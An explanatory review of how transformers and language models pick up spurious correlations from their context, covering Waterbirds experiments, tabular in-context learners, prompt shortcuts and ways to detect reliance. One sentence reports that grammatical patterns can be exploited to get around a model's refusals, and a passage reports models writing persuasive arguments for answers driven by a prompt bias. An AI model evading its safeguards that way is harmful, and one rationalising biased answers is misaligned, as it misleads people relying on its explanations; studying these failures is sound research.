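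In ordinary training, the model predicts the label of each image in the sequence from that image and the labelled examples before it. The test of the trained model used 8,192 contexts built from training images, each followed by one test image, with the test images split evenly among the four groups.

Worst-group accuracy was 87.0% with four labelled examples and 84.8% with 512, so the extra examples did not help. This is in-weights learning. Every training sequence used the same rule for telling waterbirds from landbirds, so the model could store the rule in its weights. Its accuracy was close to the 84.2% that ERM reached on the same embeddings with the whole training set, as expected if the transformer had become an ordinary classifier.

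The model also relied on the background. It was considerably more accurate on the majority groups than on its worst group. Nothing in training discouraged relying on the background, because each image to be labelled came from the same distribution as the context, so the background alone predicted the correct label 90% of the time.

### Permuting the embeddings

To stop the model from storing the rule, Harutyunyan and colleagues randomly shuffled the 768 positions of the embedding, using the same order for all images in a sequence and a new order for each sequence. A stored rule such as "a high value in position 12 means waterbird" then fails, because position 12 holds a different component of the embedding in each sequence. The model has to use the labelled examples to find out which positions matter.

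They first tried rotating the embeddings, which mixes the numbers as well as moving them. Generating new rotations during training was too slow. Using 10,000 stored rotations gave fewer than 50 million different training examples, which the model still partly memorised.

With permutations, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.9% with four examples and 92.6% with 512. The four-example accuracy was lower than without permutations, which is a sign that the permutations worked, since a model without a stored rule should do badly with so few examples. The worst group still scored about five points below the majority groups.

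### Queries that break the correlation

The other remedy draws the queries evenly from the four groups but keeps the correlation between bird and background in the context. The background alone then predicts a query's label no better than chance, so relying on it no longer lowers the training loss. Each sequence simulates a move from an environment with the correlation to one without it.

Balancing only the last image of each sequence is not enough, because ordinary training also scores predictions for the earlier images, which still have the correlation. When Harutyunyan and colleagues tried this, the model behaved much like an ordinary one at shorter context lengths. Scoring only the last prediction would avoid the problem, but training would be slower because the model would learn from one prediction per sequence instead of hundreds.

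Their solution was to insert a separate query after each labelled example:

$$(x_1, y_1, q_1, x_2, y_2, q_2, \ldots, x_n, y_n, q_n)$$

The model predicts the label of every $q_i$, and the loss is the average over these predictions. The inserted queries must not affect each other or the context, so the researchers changed the attention mask, which determines the elements each element can read. If the elements are numbered from 1 to $3n$, every third one is a query, and element $i$ can read element $j$ only when $M_{ij} = 1$:

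$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i < j \\ 0 & \text{if } i > j \text{ and } j \text{ is a multiple of } 3 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, $q_2$ can attend to $x_1$, $y_1$, $x_2$, $y_2$ and itself, but not $q_1$. Each query also has the position number that the next context image would have, so the model processes the context as if the queries were absent. One pass over a sequence therefore trains the model on balanced queries at every context length from 1 to $n$.

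The method can balance the queries only if the background of each training image is known. The trained model does not need this information at test time unless the training contexts also included it.

### A harder version of Waterbirds

On Waterbirds, balanced queries made little difference once the embeddings were permuted. With 512 examples, worst-group accuracy was 92.0% with balanced queries and 92.6% without. This is probably because DINOv2 embeddings contain much more information about the bird than about the background. A linear classifier trained on 512 embeddings identified the bird about 95% of the time and the background only about 65%. With embeddings from ResNet-50, an older image network, the figures were about 85% and 81%.

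*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports a similar contrast between image networks. Before any correction for the background, accuracy on images of waterbirds on land was 96.7% with DINOv2 and 50.7% with CLIP. A learner tested on DINOv2 embeddings therefore has little reason to rely on the background.

Harutyunyan and colleagues made Waterbirds-severe, a harder variant of Waterbirds. They added a fixed vector to the embeddings of all images with one background and subtracted it from the embeddings of those with the other. The vector was as long as the average embedding, and a linear classifier could then identify the background every time.

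The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for models trained and tested on the same version of the dataset. It includes three conventional methods that learned from each context separately: ERM; nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar context image; and GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of the worst group and so requires the background of each context image.

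| Method | Waterbirds, 4 examples | Waterbirds, 512 examples | Harder variant, 4 examples | Harder variant, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.0 | 84.8 | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary training, permuted | 70.9 | 92.6 | 10.9 | 77.5 |
| Balanced queries | 87.9 | 86.9 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| Balanced queries, permuted | 68.4 | 92.0 | 61.9 | 90.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.3 | 93.4 | 5.4 | 71.2 |
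| ERM | 63.0 | 88.5 | 6.8 | 75.7 |
| GroupDRO | 64.6 | 91.1 | 7.4 | 86.9 |

In the harder variant, the two remedies work only together. Permutations alone make the model use its context, but the context leads it to rely on the background. With only balanced queries, the model can still memorise the training images, and a network that fits every training image gains little from seeing the minority groups more often.

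The model with both remedies beat all three conventional methods at every context length in the harder variant. On the original Waterbirds, it beat ERM and GroupDRO at nearly every length, but nearest neighbour beat it at longer contexts, which is another sign that the background matters little in these embeddings.

With four examples in context, the transformer scored 62%, while the conventional methods scored between 5% and 7%. A context that short usually contains no minority examples, so nothing in it shows that the bird matters more than the background. This suggests that the transformer learned from its training sequences which feature is spurious. Permutations do not prevent this, because the added vector has the same length and takes only two values whatever the order of the positions. The model could have learned to recognise it by these properties.

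The comparison with GroupDRO is uneven because GroupDRO had only the context, whereas the transformer had already trained on two million sequences with the same spurious feature. Harutyunyan and colleagues checked whether the transformer had memorised the task despite the permutations. They rotated the embeddings at test time, which should lower accuracy if the model relies on recognising permuted versions of familiar embeddings, but accuracy hardly changed. The model is therefore unlikely to have stored the rule for recognising birds, though it could still have learned to discount the background.

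The settings of every method were also chosen by its test performance, which tends to inflate scores. On both versions of Waterbirds, choosing them with held-out validation images instead made no significant difference.

### Faces and sentences

The remedies also helped on CelebA, a set of face photographs, where nobody had strengthened the spurious feature. The task was to tell blond people from others, and blond men made up only 5% of each context. On MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Negation words such as "never" are a spurious feature there because they are more common in contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) with 512 examples.

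| Method | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.2 | 84.1 |
| Ordinary training, permuted | 26.0 | 87.5 |
| Balanced queries, permuted | 68.5 | 87.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 37.8 | 86.5 |
| ERM | 49.9 | 87.6 |
| GroupDRO | 61.5 | 87.2 |

The CelebA results are the clearest evidence that ordinary training makes a model rely on a naturally occurring spurious feature. The model misclassified about three quarters of the examples in its worst group, and permutations alone did not help. On MultiNLI, the methods in the lower five rows perform so similarly that the experiment hardly distinguishes them.

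A larger transformer with 120 million parameters did worse on CelebA. With both remedies, it scored 55.5%, and its results varied widely between training runs. Harutyunyan and colleagues suspect the cause was the learning rate and training length, which they had tuned for the smaller model, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

### What the model learned to ignore

A model that has learned a general method for dealing with spurious features should also handle new ones. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on the model trained with both remedies on the original Waterbirds.

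The model did well on new tasks that had no spurious feature. With 100 labelled examples, it distinguished pairs of bird species with 99.7% accuracy, although these photographs came from the same collection as the birds in Waterbirds. With 512 examples, it distinguished amphibians and mammals of various kinds with 98.5% accuracy. Swapping the two labels in Waterbirds lowered overall accuracy by only about two points and worst-group accuracy by about five, so the model was using the labels in its context rather than simply attaching a fixed meaning to each.

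On the harder variant, however, it classified 100% of majority examples correctly and 0% of minority examples. It followed the added vector every time, even though the context contained about 50 minority examples as evidence against doing so. ERM, which has no special protection against spurious features, reached 75.7% accuracy in its worst group with contexts of the same kind.

Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to ignore one particular feature, the background as DINOv2 represents it. When they tested this by asking the model to predict the background instead of the bird, its accuracy was 54.4% overall and 9.3% in the worst group. The type of bird, now the spurious feature, could have misled the model, so they repeated the test with contexts in which bird and background were unrelated. Accuracy was still just 58.5% overall and 41.3% in the worst group.

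This result is weaker than it looks because the embeddings contain little information about the background. A linear classifier given the same number of examples scored only about 65%, so 58.5% is not far below what a simple method could achieve.

Probing internal representations gives more direct evidence. The researchers ran each model on 1,024 sequences and recorded its representations of the query at several layers. They trained a linear classifier to predict the background from half of these representations and tested it on the other half. The background became harder to predict between the input and the final layer in the model with both remedies, but not in the ordinarily trained model. The model with both remedies had apparently learned to filter out the background, which would explain both its success on Waterbirds and its failure when a different vector carried the same information.

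### Training on many artificial tasks

If a model learns to ignore whichever spurious feature it trains on, varying that feature might teach it a more general method. Harutyunyan and colleagues created this variety using iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. They trained on 191 categories and kept 48 for testing, including all the amphibians and mammals. Each sequence used two categories, which allows more than 18,000 pairs.

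They planted a spurious feature by exchanging parts of image embeddings. For each pair of categories, such as two kinds of beetle, they chose up to 199 of the 768 embedding positions at random. In 10% of each category's context images, they replaced the values at those positions with values from images of the other category. The chosen positions therefore indicated the right category in 90% of the context images and the wrong one in the rest. Half of the queries had exchanged values. The categories and positions changed from sequence to sequence, so the model could not learn to ignore a fixed set of positions.

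Two additions improved the results. The first gave the model each context example's spurious feature as well as its label, which together define the example's group. The second replaced a quarter of the queries with images already in the context, so the model could look up their labels. This encourages induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what followed it. In typical runs, the loss began to fall after about 3,000 training steps instead of about 10,000.

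With 400 examples from unfamiliar categories, the best model classified 99.1% of minority examples correctly, but GroupDRO reached 99.0%, nearest neighbour 98.8%, and a model with ordinary training and permutations 98.2%. The planted feature left at least 569 of the 768 values in each embedding unchanged, so it was probably too easy to avoid for this test to separate good methods from mediocre ones.

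Waterbirds was a better test because neither the images nor the spurious feature came from the training data. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) with 256 examples.

| Method | Waterbirds | Harder variant |
|---|---|---|
| Best iNaturalist model | 92.2 | 2.3 |
| Same model without permutations | 85.4 | 61.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92.0 | 61.7 |
| ERM | 88.1 | 65.4 |
| GroupDRO | 89.8 | 78.6 |

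On the original dataset, the best model did as well as one trained on Waterbirds. On the harder variant, it misclassified nearly every example in its worst group, even though it received the background of each context image as input. Harutyunyan and colleagues varied the length of the added vector and found that the model generalised well until the vector was about 40% as long as the average embedding.

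They suggest that the model had specialised in the kind of spurious feature they planted, which affects only some positions, whereas the added vector changes all of them. They do not know why models trained with permutations fail more badly. One possibility is that a model trained without permutations stores which positions usually distinguish living things, and so depends less on a misleading context. The model trained without permutations scored about 52% on the harder variant with only four examples, compared with less than 2% for the model trained with them.

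### Earlier evidence from regression

Unfamiliar inputs can defeat a trained in-context learner even without a spurious feature. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each sequence had its own random coefficients $\beta$, and the model had to predict $y = \beta^\top x + \varepsilon$ for a new input after reading examples of inputs and outputs. If the coefficients are independent with variance 1 and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best prediction for a query $x$ is

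$$x^\top (\mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{X} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{y}$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ hold the inputs and outputs in the context. This is ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. The formula is correct wherever the inputs lie, so a model that had truly learned it would have no trouble with new inputs.

In training, each input had ten coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. At test time, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz moved the mean of every coordinate to 2 for a mild shift and to 4 for a severe one. A typical training input is about 3.2 from the origin, and the centres of the shifted inputs are 6.3 and 12.6 from it. The transformers stayed close to least squares on unshifted inputs and got somewhat worse under the mild shift. Under the severe shift, they no longer learned from their context. A simpler network that averaged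 over the examples did worse on unshifted inputs and became erratic even under the mild shift. The models' ranking on unshifted inputs did not predict their ranking on shifted ones.

The added vector in the harder Waterbirds variant also makes the inputs unfamiliar, which may contribute to the failure there. Unfamiliarity cannot fully explain the failure of the model trained on Waterbirds, because it should also cause mistakes on majority examples, and that model classified all of them correctly.

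### In-context learners for tables

TabPFN is a transformer that reads a table of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new rows in one pass. Its developers trained it on millions of synthetic datasets, so it cannot store the answer to any single task. It also processes the columns as an unordered set, which prevents it from learning spurious correlations with column order, as *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) points out. This has much the same effect as permuting embeddings, but a column's values can still be spuriously correlated with the labels.

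*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) notes that the context and queries in TabPFN's training come from the same process. Such training does not teach a model to discount correlations in its context, just as ordinary training on Waterbirds does not teach a model to discount correlations in its training data.

Many of the synthetic datasets used to train TabPFN come from structural causal models, which compute each variable from its causes. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) suggests that this could make TabPFN less reliant on spurious correlations, but adds that detailed evaluation was lacking. *TabPFN* (2025), which explains the model to statisticians, reports that the model sometimes beat specialised methods under covariate shift. Covariate shift is a different problem, because the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

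Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Entangled by Design*, tested directly whether transformers trained to classify in context rely on spurious features. In their artificial data, the outcome $Y$, such as a patient's recovery, depends on a causal signal $C$ and a hidden factor. The hidden factor also affects $S$, an artefact of the hospital's equipment, so $S$ predicts $Y$ without causing it. The table has separate columns for $C$ and $\alpha S$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the artefact. If $C$ and $S$ each have variance 1, ridge regression on a very large context gives the $C$ column a weight of $\rho_C/(1+\lambda)$ and the $\alpha S$ column a weight of $\rho_S/(\alpha + \lambda/\alpha)$.

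Here $\rho_C$ and $\rho_S$ are the covariances of $C$ and $S$ with the outcome, and $\lambda$ is the shrinkage strength. The weight on the artefact is zero only if $\rho_S$ is zero, so neither more examples nor stronger shrinkage removes it.

To measure reliance, Vlontzos and colleagues replaced $S$ with values from another environment, recorded how much the predictions changed on average, and divided this by the change from replacing $C$. A ratio above 1 means the predictions depend more on the artefact than on the cause. With $\rho_S = 0.7$, $\rho_C = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 1$, the measured ratio was 3.56 for ridge regression, close to the theoretical value of 3.54, and 5.78 for TabPFN. But TabPFN had a higher ratio than ridge regression in only 15 of 64 settings, mostly those where the artefact was strongest.

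Longer contexts strengthened whichever signal was already dominant. As the context grew from 16 to 512 examples, the ratio for ridge regression rose from 2.00 to 3.48 when the artefact dominated and fell from 1.09 to 0.79 when the cause did. TabPFN followed the same pattern. For ridge regression, this happens because a short context gives noisy weights, and more examples bring them closer to the values in the two formulas.

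The ratio does not measure harm, though. In the setting where TabPFN's ratio was 5.78, its typical error in new environments was 3.49, compared with 5.15 for ridge regression. Vlontzos and colleagues also reduced TabPFN's ratio to 0.07 by adding copies of the context rows in which they replaced the artefact with one from another environment, but its error did not improve, at 3.54.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning*, study transformers whose training data contain hidden factors of this kind. They prove that the bias in the predictions grows in proportion to the strength of the confounding, and report that a very small number of unconfounded examples in the context can correct it.

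Training on simulated shifts has had mixed results for tables, as it did for images. Drift-Resilient TabPFN is a version of TabPFN trained on synthetic data whose causal relations change over time. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 14 datasets, and every dataset where a shift had seriously harmed the standard model's performance remained a problem. On Waterbirds, Drift-Resilient TabPFN did measurably worse than the standard model.

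## Do large language models pick up spurious correlations from their prompts?

Language models can pick up a spurious correlation from a few examples in a prompt, even when every example is labeled correctly. Small models released before 2023 did so readily, while GPT-4 ignored one misleading pattern and followed another. No one appears to have published a test of the frontier models of late 2026 using deliberately planted spurious correlations, but related experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that patterns in a prompt can still mislead newer models.

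Unlike the transformers trained from scratch on image sequences, a language model has already learned a lot about most tasks during pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of text. Its mistakes can therefore come from the examples in the prompt or from biases it learned in pretraining.

### Planting a shortcut in the examples

The standard experiment adds a marker, such as a word, a symbol or a style of writing, to every example with one label. The researchers then put the same marker in a query with a different label. Here is a short version for film reviews:

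| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| A warm and very funny film. Water. | positive |
| Two hours of my life, wasted. | negative |
| The whole cast is superb. Water. | positive |
| The plot makes no sense. | negative |
| Dull, clumsy and far too long. Water. | ? |

The last review is clearly negative, but a model that relies on the word "water" will label it positive. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes a multiple-choice version in which a small black square marks the correct option in every example but a wrong option in the query.

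A wrong answer does not prove that the model used the shortcut. The marker might change the meaning of the query, or make the examples harder to learn from. To rule this out, researchers can measure accuracy with the marker in the examples only, in the query only, in both and in neither. If the first subscript describes the examples and the second the query, with $c$ for clean and $m$ for marked, then

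$$\text{shortcut effect} = (A_{cm} - A_{mm}) - (A_{cc} - A_{mc})$$

The first bracket is the accuracy lost on marked queries when the examples are also marked. The second is the accuracy lost on clean queries when the examples are marked, which is not caused by following the marker.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, ran this experiment on two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT (a family of open models), up to 13 billion parameters. Most prompts had four examples. They placed the marker, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", at the end of the text. The table shows accuracy (%) on film reviews from the SST2 dataset and on product reviews.

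| Model | Film, clean | Film, word | Film, sentence | Product, clean | Product, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.2 | 50.0 | 46.1 | 52.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 63.3 | 12.2 | 15.2 | 60.0 | 10.4 |
| OPT 1.3B | 90.1 | 84.3 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 40.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 86.1 | 85.3 | 58.8 | 89.3 | 30.7 |
| OPT 6.7B | 93.5 | 85.0 | 69.9 | 89.0 | 39.8 |
| OPT 13B | 96.0 | 75.4 | 62.3 | 92.3 | 57.7 |

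The controls suggest that most of the loss comes from the shortcut. For the largest OPT model on film reviews, adding the marker sentence only to the examples lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, and adding it only to the queries changed accuracy by less than 4. Adding it to both lowered accuracy by 33.7 points, so the shortcut accounts for at least 26 points of the loss. A model can evidently follow a shortcut without being able to do the task, since the smallest GPT-2 model classified clean product reviews no better than chance, yet the marker lowered its accuracy to 9.9%.

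When the marker was subtler, such as a Shakespearean or biblical style used in the examples with one label, accuracy still fell noticeably on queries that broke the pattern. Choosing examples that gave high accuracy on ordinary reviews did not prevent this drop.

The effect of the number of examples is harder to explain. As prompts grew from two to eight examples, the damage generally shrank, although the marker still matched the label every time. In prompts with eight examples, marking one example did more damage than marking all four that shared its label. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that models are very good at spotting shortcuts. But one marked example is weaker evidence of a correlation than four, so the models were probably not estimating how reliable the marker was.

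### Do larger models rely more on shortcuts?

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, but their results are mixed. When the marker was the sentence, the largest of the four OPT models lost the most accuracy on film reviews but the least on product reviews. When it was the common word, the largest model lost the most on both. In another task, the models had to extract the name of a film's director. A marker surrounded the director's name in the examples but an actor's name in the query. When that marker was a word, the smallest OPT model lost 15.6 points and the largest lost 6.6. Larger models also tend to start from higher accuracy, so their accuracy can fall further.

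*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports on a competition for tasks on which larger models do worse. One prize-winning task, Hindsight Neglect, gives clearer evidence over a wider range of model sizes. Each question describes a bet and its outcome, and asks whether taking the bet was the right decision. In all ten examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, but the query breaks this pattern. In one query, someone had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and won. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so the intended answer is no, but the outcome suggests yes.

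The smallest models scored near chance, and somewhat larger ones did worse because they had picked up the pattern. In some families, accuracy rose again in still larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports accuracies of 46.7%, 20.0%, 44.8% and 88.3% for four versions of Google's PaLM, from smallest to largest. Accuracy also fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again for GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% for GPT-4.

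According to *Inverse Scaling*, a sufficiently capable model can infer the real task from the question and rely less on the examples. This explanation fits the results, though GPT-4 differs from its predecessors in more than size. GPT-4 can still pick up spurious correlations from its prompt. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using prompts with sixteen examples in which a particular sentence structure always had the same answer. GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead overall, but one pattern involving verbs completely determined GPT-4's predictions, while another pattern had little effect on either model. The paper compared these results with those from prompts without examples, so some of the change could come from adding examples of any kind.

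### Shortcuts from the prompt and from pretraining

Correlations in prompts are usually weaker outside experiments. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, studied patterns that arose by accident in standard language datasets, like the link between negation words and contradictions in MultiNLI. They prompted LLaMA and Alpaca models (7 to 65 billion parameters) with examples from these datasets, and compared them with smaller RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the same tasks. They tested all the models on ordinary questions and on questions designed to break the patterns.

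Accuracy dropped much less from the first kind of question to the second for the prompted models than for the trained ones. This is consistent with the results with planted markers, because a natural correlation may not appear in a short prompt. If a cue matches the label in 70% of examples, it matches every label in only 24% of prompts with four examples. Training on a whole dataset reveals such a cue much more reliably.

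A model can fail on questions that break a pattern even when the prompt doesn't contain that pattern. To find out where the mistake comes from, researchers can keep the query fixed and change only the examples. If accuracy recovers when the examples no longer contain the pattern, the model learned the shortcut from the prompt. If the model makes the same mistake with examples that lack the pattern, or with no examples, the shortcut probably came from pretraining, unless the question is too hard for the model.

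Weber and colleagues made this comparison by replacing the examples with ones without the accidental patterns. The prompted models' scores on the difficult questions barely changed, so the patterns in the original examples had done little harm.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found what looks like a shortcut from training. They gave models simple questions that resemble famous puzzles. In one, the models were told that in a room of a certain number of people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and were then asked how many rooms there are. Two reasoning models, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1, often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve that instead of answering "one", even though the prompt had no examples to teach them this.

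Sentence structure can have a similar effect. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate certain grammatical patterns with certain topics, and that an attacker can exploit the association to get around a model's refusals. For GPT-4o and Llama 4, the cause is uncertain because nobody outside the companies can check whether the training data contained the correlation.

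When a cue helps a model answer correctly, removing the cue can also show that the model relied on it. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts an answer as shortcut reasoning if the model is correct with a hint in the prompt and wrong without the hint.

### Does reasoning help?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This can help them disregard an irrelevant marker, but it can also produce a convincing justification for following it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the correct option in the prompt's examples was always in the same position, such as B. When this bias led models to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for it.

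*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained specifically to reason mention cues from the prompt in their reasoning significantly more often than other models do. This makes the cues' influence easier to detect, but a model that mentions a cue may still follow it.

Gema and colleagues tested how the length of reasoning affects reliance on spurious features. Nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, predicted students' grades from habits such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. When the prompt contained no examples, longer reasoning made some models' predictions worse. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted the grades poorly. One model, Qwen3-32B, improved when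 told to reason for longer.

All nine models made smaller errors when given eight or sixteen examples of other students and their grades, and the length of the reasoning then made little difference for eight of them. Examples can therefore correct a mistaken assumption from pretraining as well as introduce a new one. However, the researchers drew the examples at random from the same data as the queries, so any correlations in the examples were likely to hold for the query too. The test does not show whether the models would have ignored a spurious correlation planted in the examples.

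The models' method in this experiment suggests that they might not have. In their reasoning, they looked for the most similar students among the examples and predicted from those students' grades. This works only if the similarities are relevant to the grades. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes how the same habit fails in mathematics. When a worked example shares much of its wording with a new problem, reasoning models often treat the two as equivalent and copy steps, or even the conclusion, from the example.

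### Patterns in images

Models that read both text and images can pick up the same kind of correlation from pictures. *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4V and an early version of Gemini on pairs of classes from two domains, such as two styles of picture or two locations. Each class came from only one domain in the examples and from the other domain in the queries. The table gives accuracy (%) by number of examples.

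| Model | Images | 0 examples | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Coloured digits | 89.6 | 49.0 | 78.4 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4V | Objects in different styles | 85.0 | 73.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4V | Wild animals | 80.0 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 88.0 |
| Gemini | Coloured digits | 46.9 | 64.1 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| Gemini | Objects in different styles | 93.9 | 91.9 | 94.0 | 86.0 |
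| Gemini | Wild animals | 92.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 | 93.6 |

Two examples sometimes lowered scores sharply, most of all for GPT-4V on coloured digits. With eight examples, most scores were higher than with none, even though the correlation in the examples was still perfect. The extra examples may have clarified the task. The study included no test with the same number of examples but without the correlation, so the table does not show how much of each change the correlation caused.

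The balance of labels among the examples also affected accuracy. On a set of medical scans, GPT-4V scored 54.0% when its eight examples were split evenly between two classes and 44.5% when they were split seven to one. On another medical dataset, Gemini's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 69.9% when the split became seven to one. But an uneven split raised GPT-4V's accuracy on that second dataset by up to 4.1 points.

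The most recent evidence comes from a task without labelled examples. *Pattern over Pixels* (Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3 and Gemini Flash 3.0, on 30 webpages. Each page contained a row or stack of similar elements, and the researchers made one of them 10% or 20% larger or smaller than the rest. The model received a screenshot and the page's code with that element's size missing, and had to fill in the number. The code listed the other elements at 100%, while the screenshot showed the altered element's real size.

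On average, the models answered "100%" for 69.8% of the altered boxes and gave the right size for only 21.2%. For the altered pieces of text, they answered "100%" in 80.2% of cases and gave the right size in only 7.9%. Codex 5.3 did best, with 68.6% accuracy on boxes but only 13.9% on text.

Difficulty seeing the change may explain some of these errors, but it cannot explain all of them. If a model cannot see that a word is 10% larger than its neighbours, 100% is a sensible guess, and the bias was stronger when the change was harder to see. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly measured one box at about 118%, which rounds to 120%, and then answered 100% to match the others. Models that reasoned more were less biased overall. The surrounding code is only loosely comparable to a set of labelled examples, so the experiment does not show how these models would respond to a planted word.

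### When is following the pattern a mistake?

If two rules fit every example in a prompt, the examples alone cannot show which one the user intended. A model that picks the "wrong" rule may have interpreted an ambiguous request differently from the experimenter. For example, someone who sees a black square beside every correct answer could reasonably conclude that the square marks the answer.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, measured which rule a model uses when the examples in its prompt fit more than one. One of their prompts labels positive film reviews 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could mean sentiment or topic. The model's label for a positive restaurant review then shows which rule it is using. They tested two versions of GPT-3 with sixteen examples per prompt. Both versions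 used sentiment much more often than features such as topic, length or punctuation. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the basic version tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to use meaning.

More examples of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity, because both rules predict every label perfectly. Which rule the model follows depends on its prior and on any other information in the prompt. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the labels were words such as "positive" and "negative", which indicate that the task is to judge sentiment. Following the word "water" is therefore much harder to defend there than it would be if the labels were 0 and 1, which do not indicate the task.

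A marker can be legitimate evidence even when the task is clear. Suppose $n$ positive examples all have the marker and $n$ negative ones do not. A reader with no prior idea how often each kind of review has the marker should multiply the odds that a marked query is positive by $n+1$. With four examples in total, that is a factor of 3. If the wording alone made a review 95% likely to be negative, the marker would lower this to 86%. With sixteen examples, it would lower it to 68%. The marker should change the label only when the wording is less decisive. If the wording made a review 60% likely to be negative, four examples would be enough to make it 67% likely to be positive.

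By this standard, the OPT models gave the marker far too much weight, since they mislabelled many reviews that they had classified correctly without it. Three of the four were also misled most by the shortest prompts, which contain the least evidence that the marker means anything.

Si and colleagues also removed the ambiguity by replacing half of the sixteen examples with ones that fitted only the less obvious rule, such as labelling reviews by their length. A learner that fitted all the examples would then follow that rule. The version of GPT-3 trained on instructions did so 51.6% of the time on average, up from 30.5%. Stating the rule in an instruction worked about as well, at 54.7%, and adding an explanation to each example worked better, at 64.3%. An instruction did not help the basic version. The models' mistake here was to keep a familiar rule from pretraining despite clear evidence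 against it in the prompt.

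## How can reliance on a spurious correlation be detected?

The most reliable way to detect reliance on a spurious correlation is to test the model on labelled examples where the correlation doesn't hold. Without such examples, testers can change the model's context, examine its internal representations, or compare new inputs with the training data. Unlabelled inputs alone can show that an environment is new, but not that the model relies on a harmful correlation there.

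### Accuracy by group and context length

If testers know the label and spurious feature of each test example, they can sort the examples into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and plot each group's accuracy against context length. Yao and colleagues recommend a similar breakdown in their 2026 review. They define context-conditional risk as the expected loss in a single context, and warn that an average over contexts hides the differences that adaptive models are meant to handle.

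The warning sign is a rising average with a falling worst group. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of test images, and a model has these accuracies:

| Context examples | Background matches | Background conflicts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% | 89.5% |
| 16 | 94% | 70% | 92.8% |
| 128 | 98% | 50% | 95.6% |

Average accuracy improves by six points, but the model gets much worse at recognising birds on the wrong background, so reporting only the average would make the context look helpful.

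A flat curve suggests that the model does not use its context, as with the ordinarily trained model of Harutyunyan and colleagues on Waterbirds. A rising curve for the worst group does not rule out reliance on the background. On their harder variant, the model trained with permuted embeddings but without balanced queries still relied on the background, yet its worst group improved steeply because longer contexts contain more birds on the wrong background. Testers should therefore also look at the gap between the groups at each length.

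An accuracy gap between groups can have causes other than reliance on a spurious correlation. Waterbirds photographed on land might be harder to recognise because grass hides their feet. Accuracy measured on small groups is also noisy. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups and each group has 50 test images, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 74%.

Yao and colleagues also propose a measure called adaptation efficiency, the reduction in risk after the model reads $k$ examples from context $c$:

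$$AE_k(c) = R(\hat f_0 \mid c) - R(\hat f_{S_k} \mid c)$$

Here $\hat f_0$ is a baseline that does not adapt and $\hat f_{S_k}$ is the adapted predictor. The result depends heavily on the baseline. On Camelyon17, for example, ICRM with context beat ERM by a wide margin but did no better than ICRM without context. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of context, because it uses the same model. Adaptation efficiency also includes the full gain from using a fragile correlation, as long as the correlation holds in the test data.

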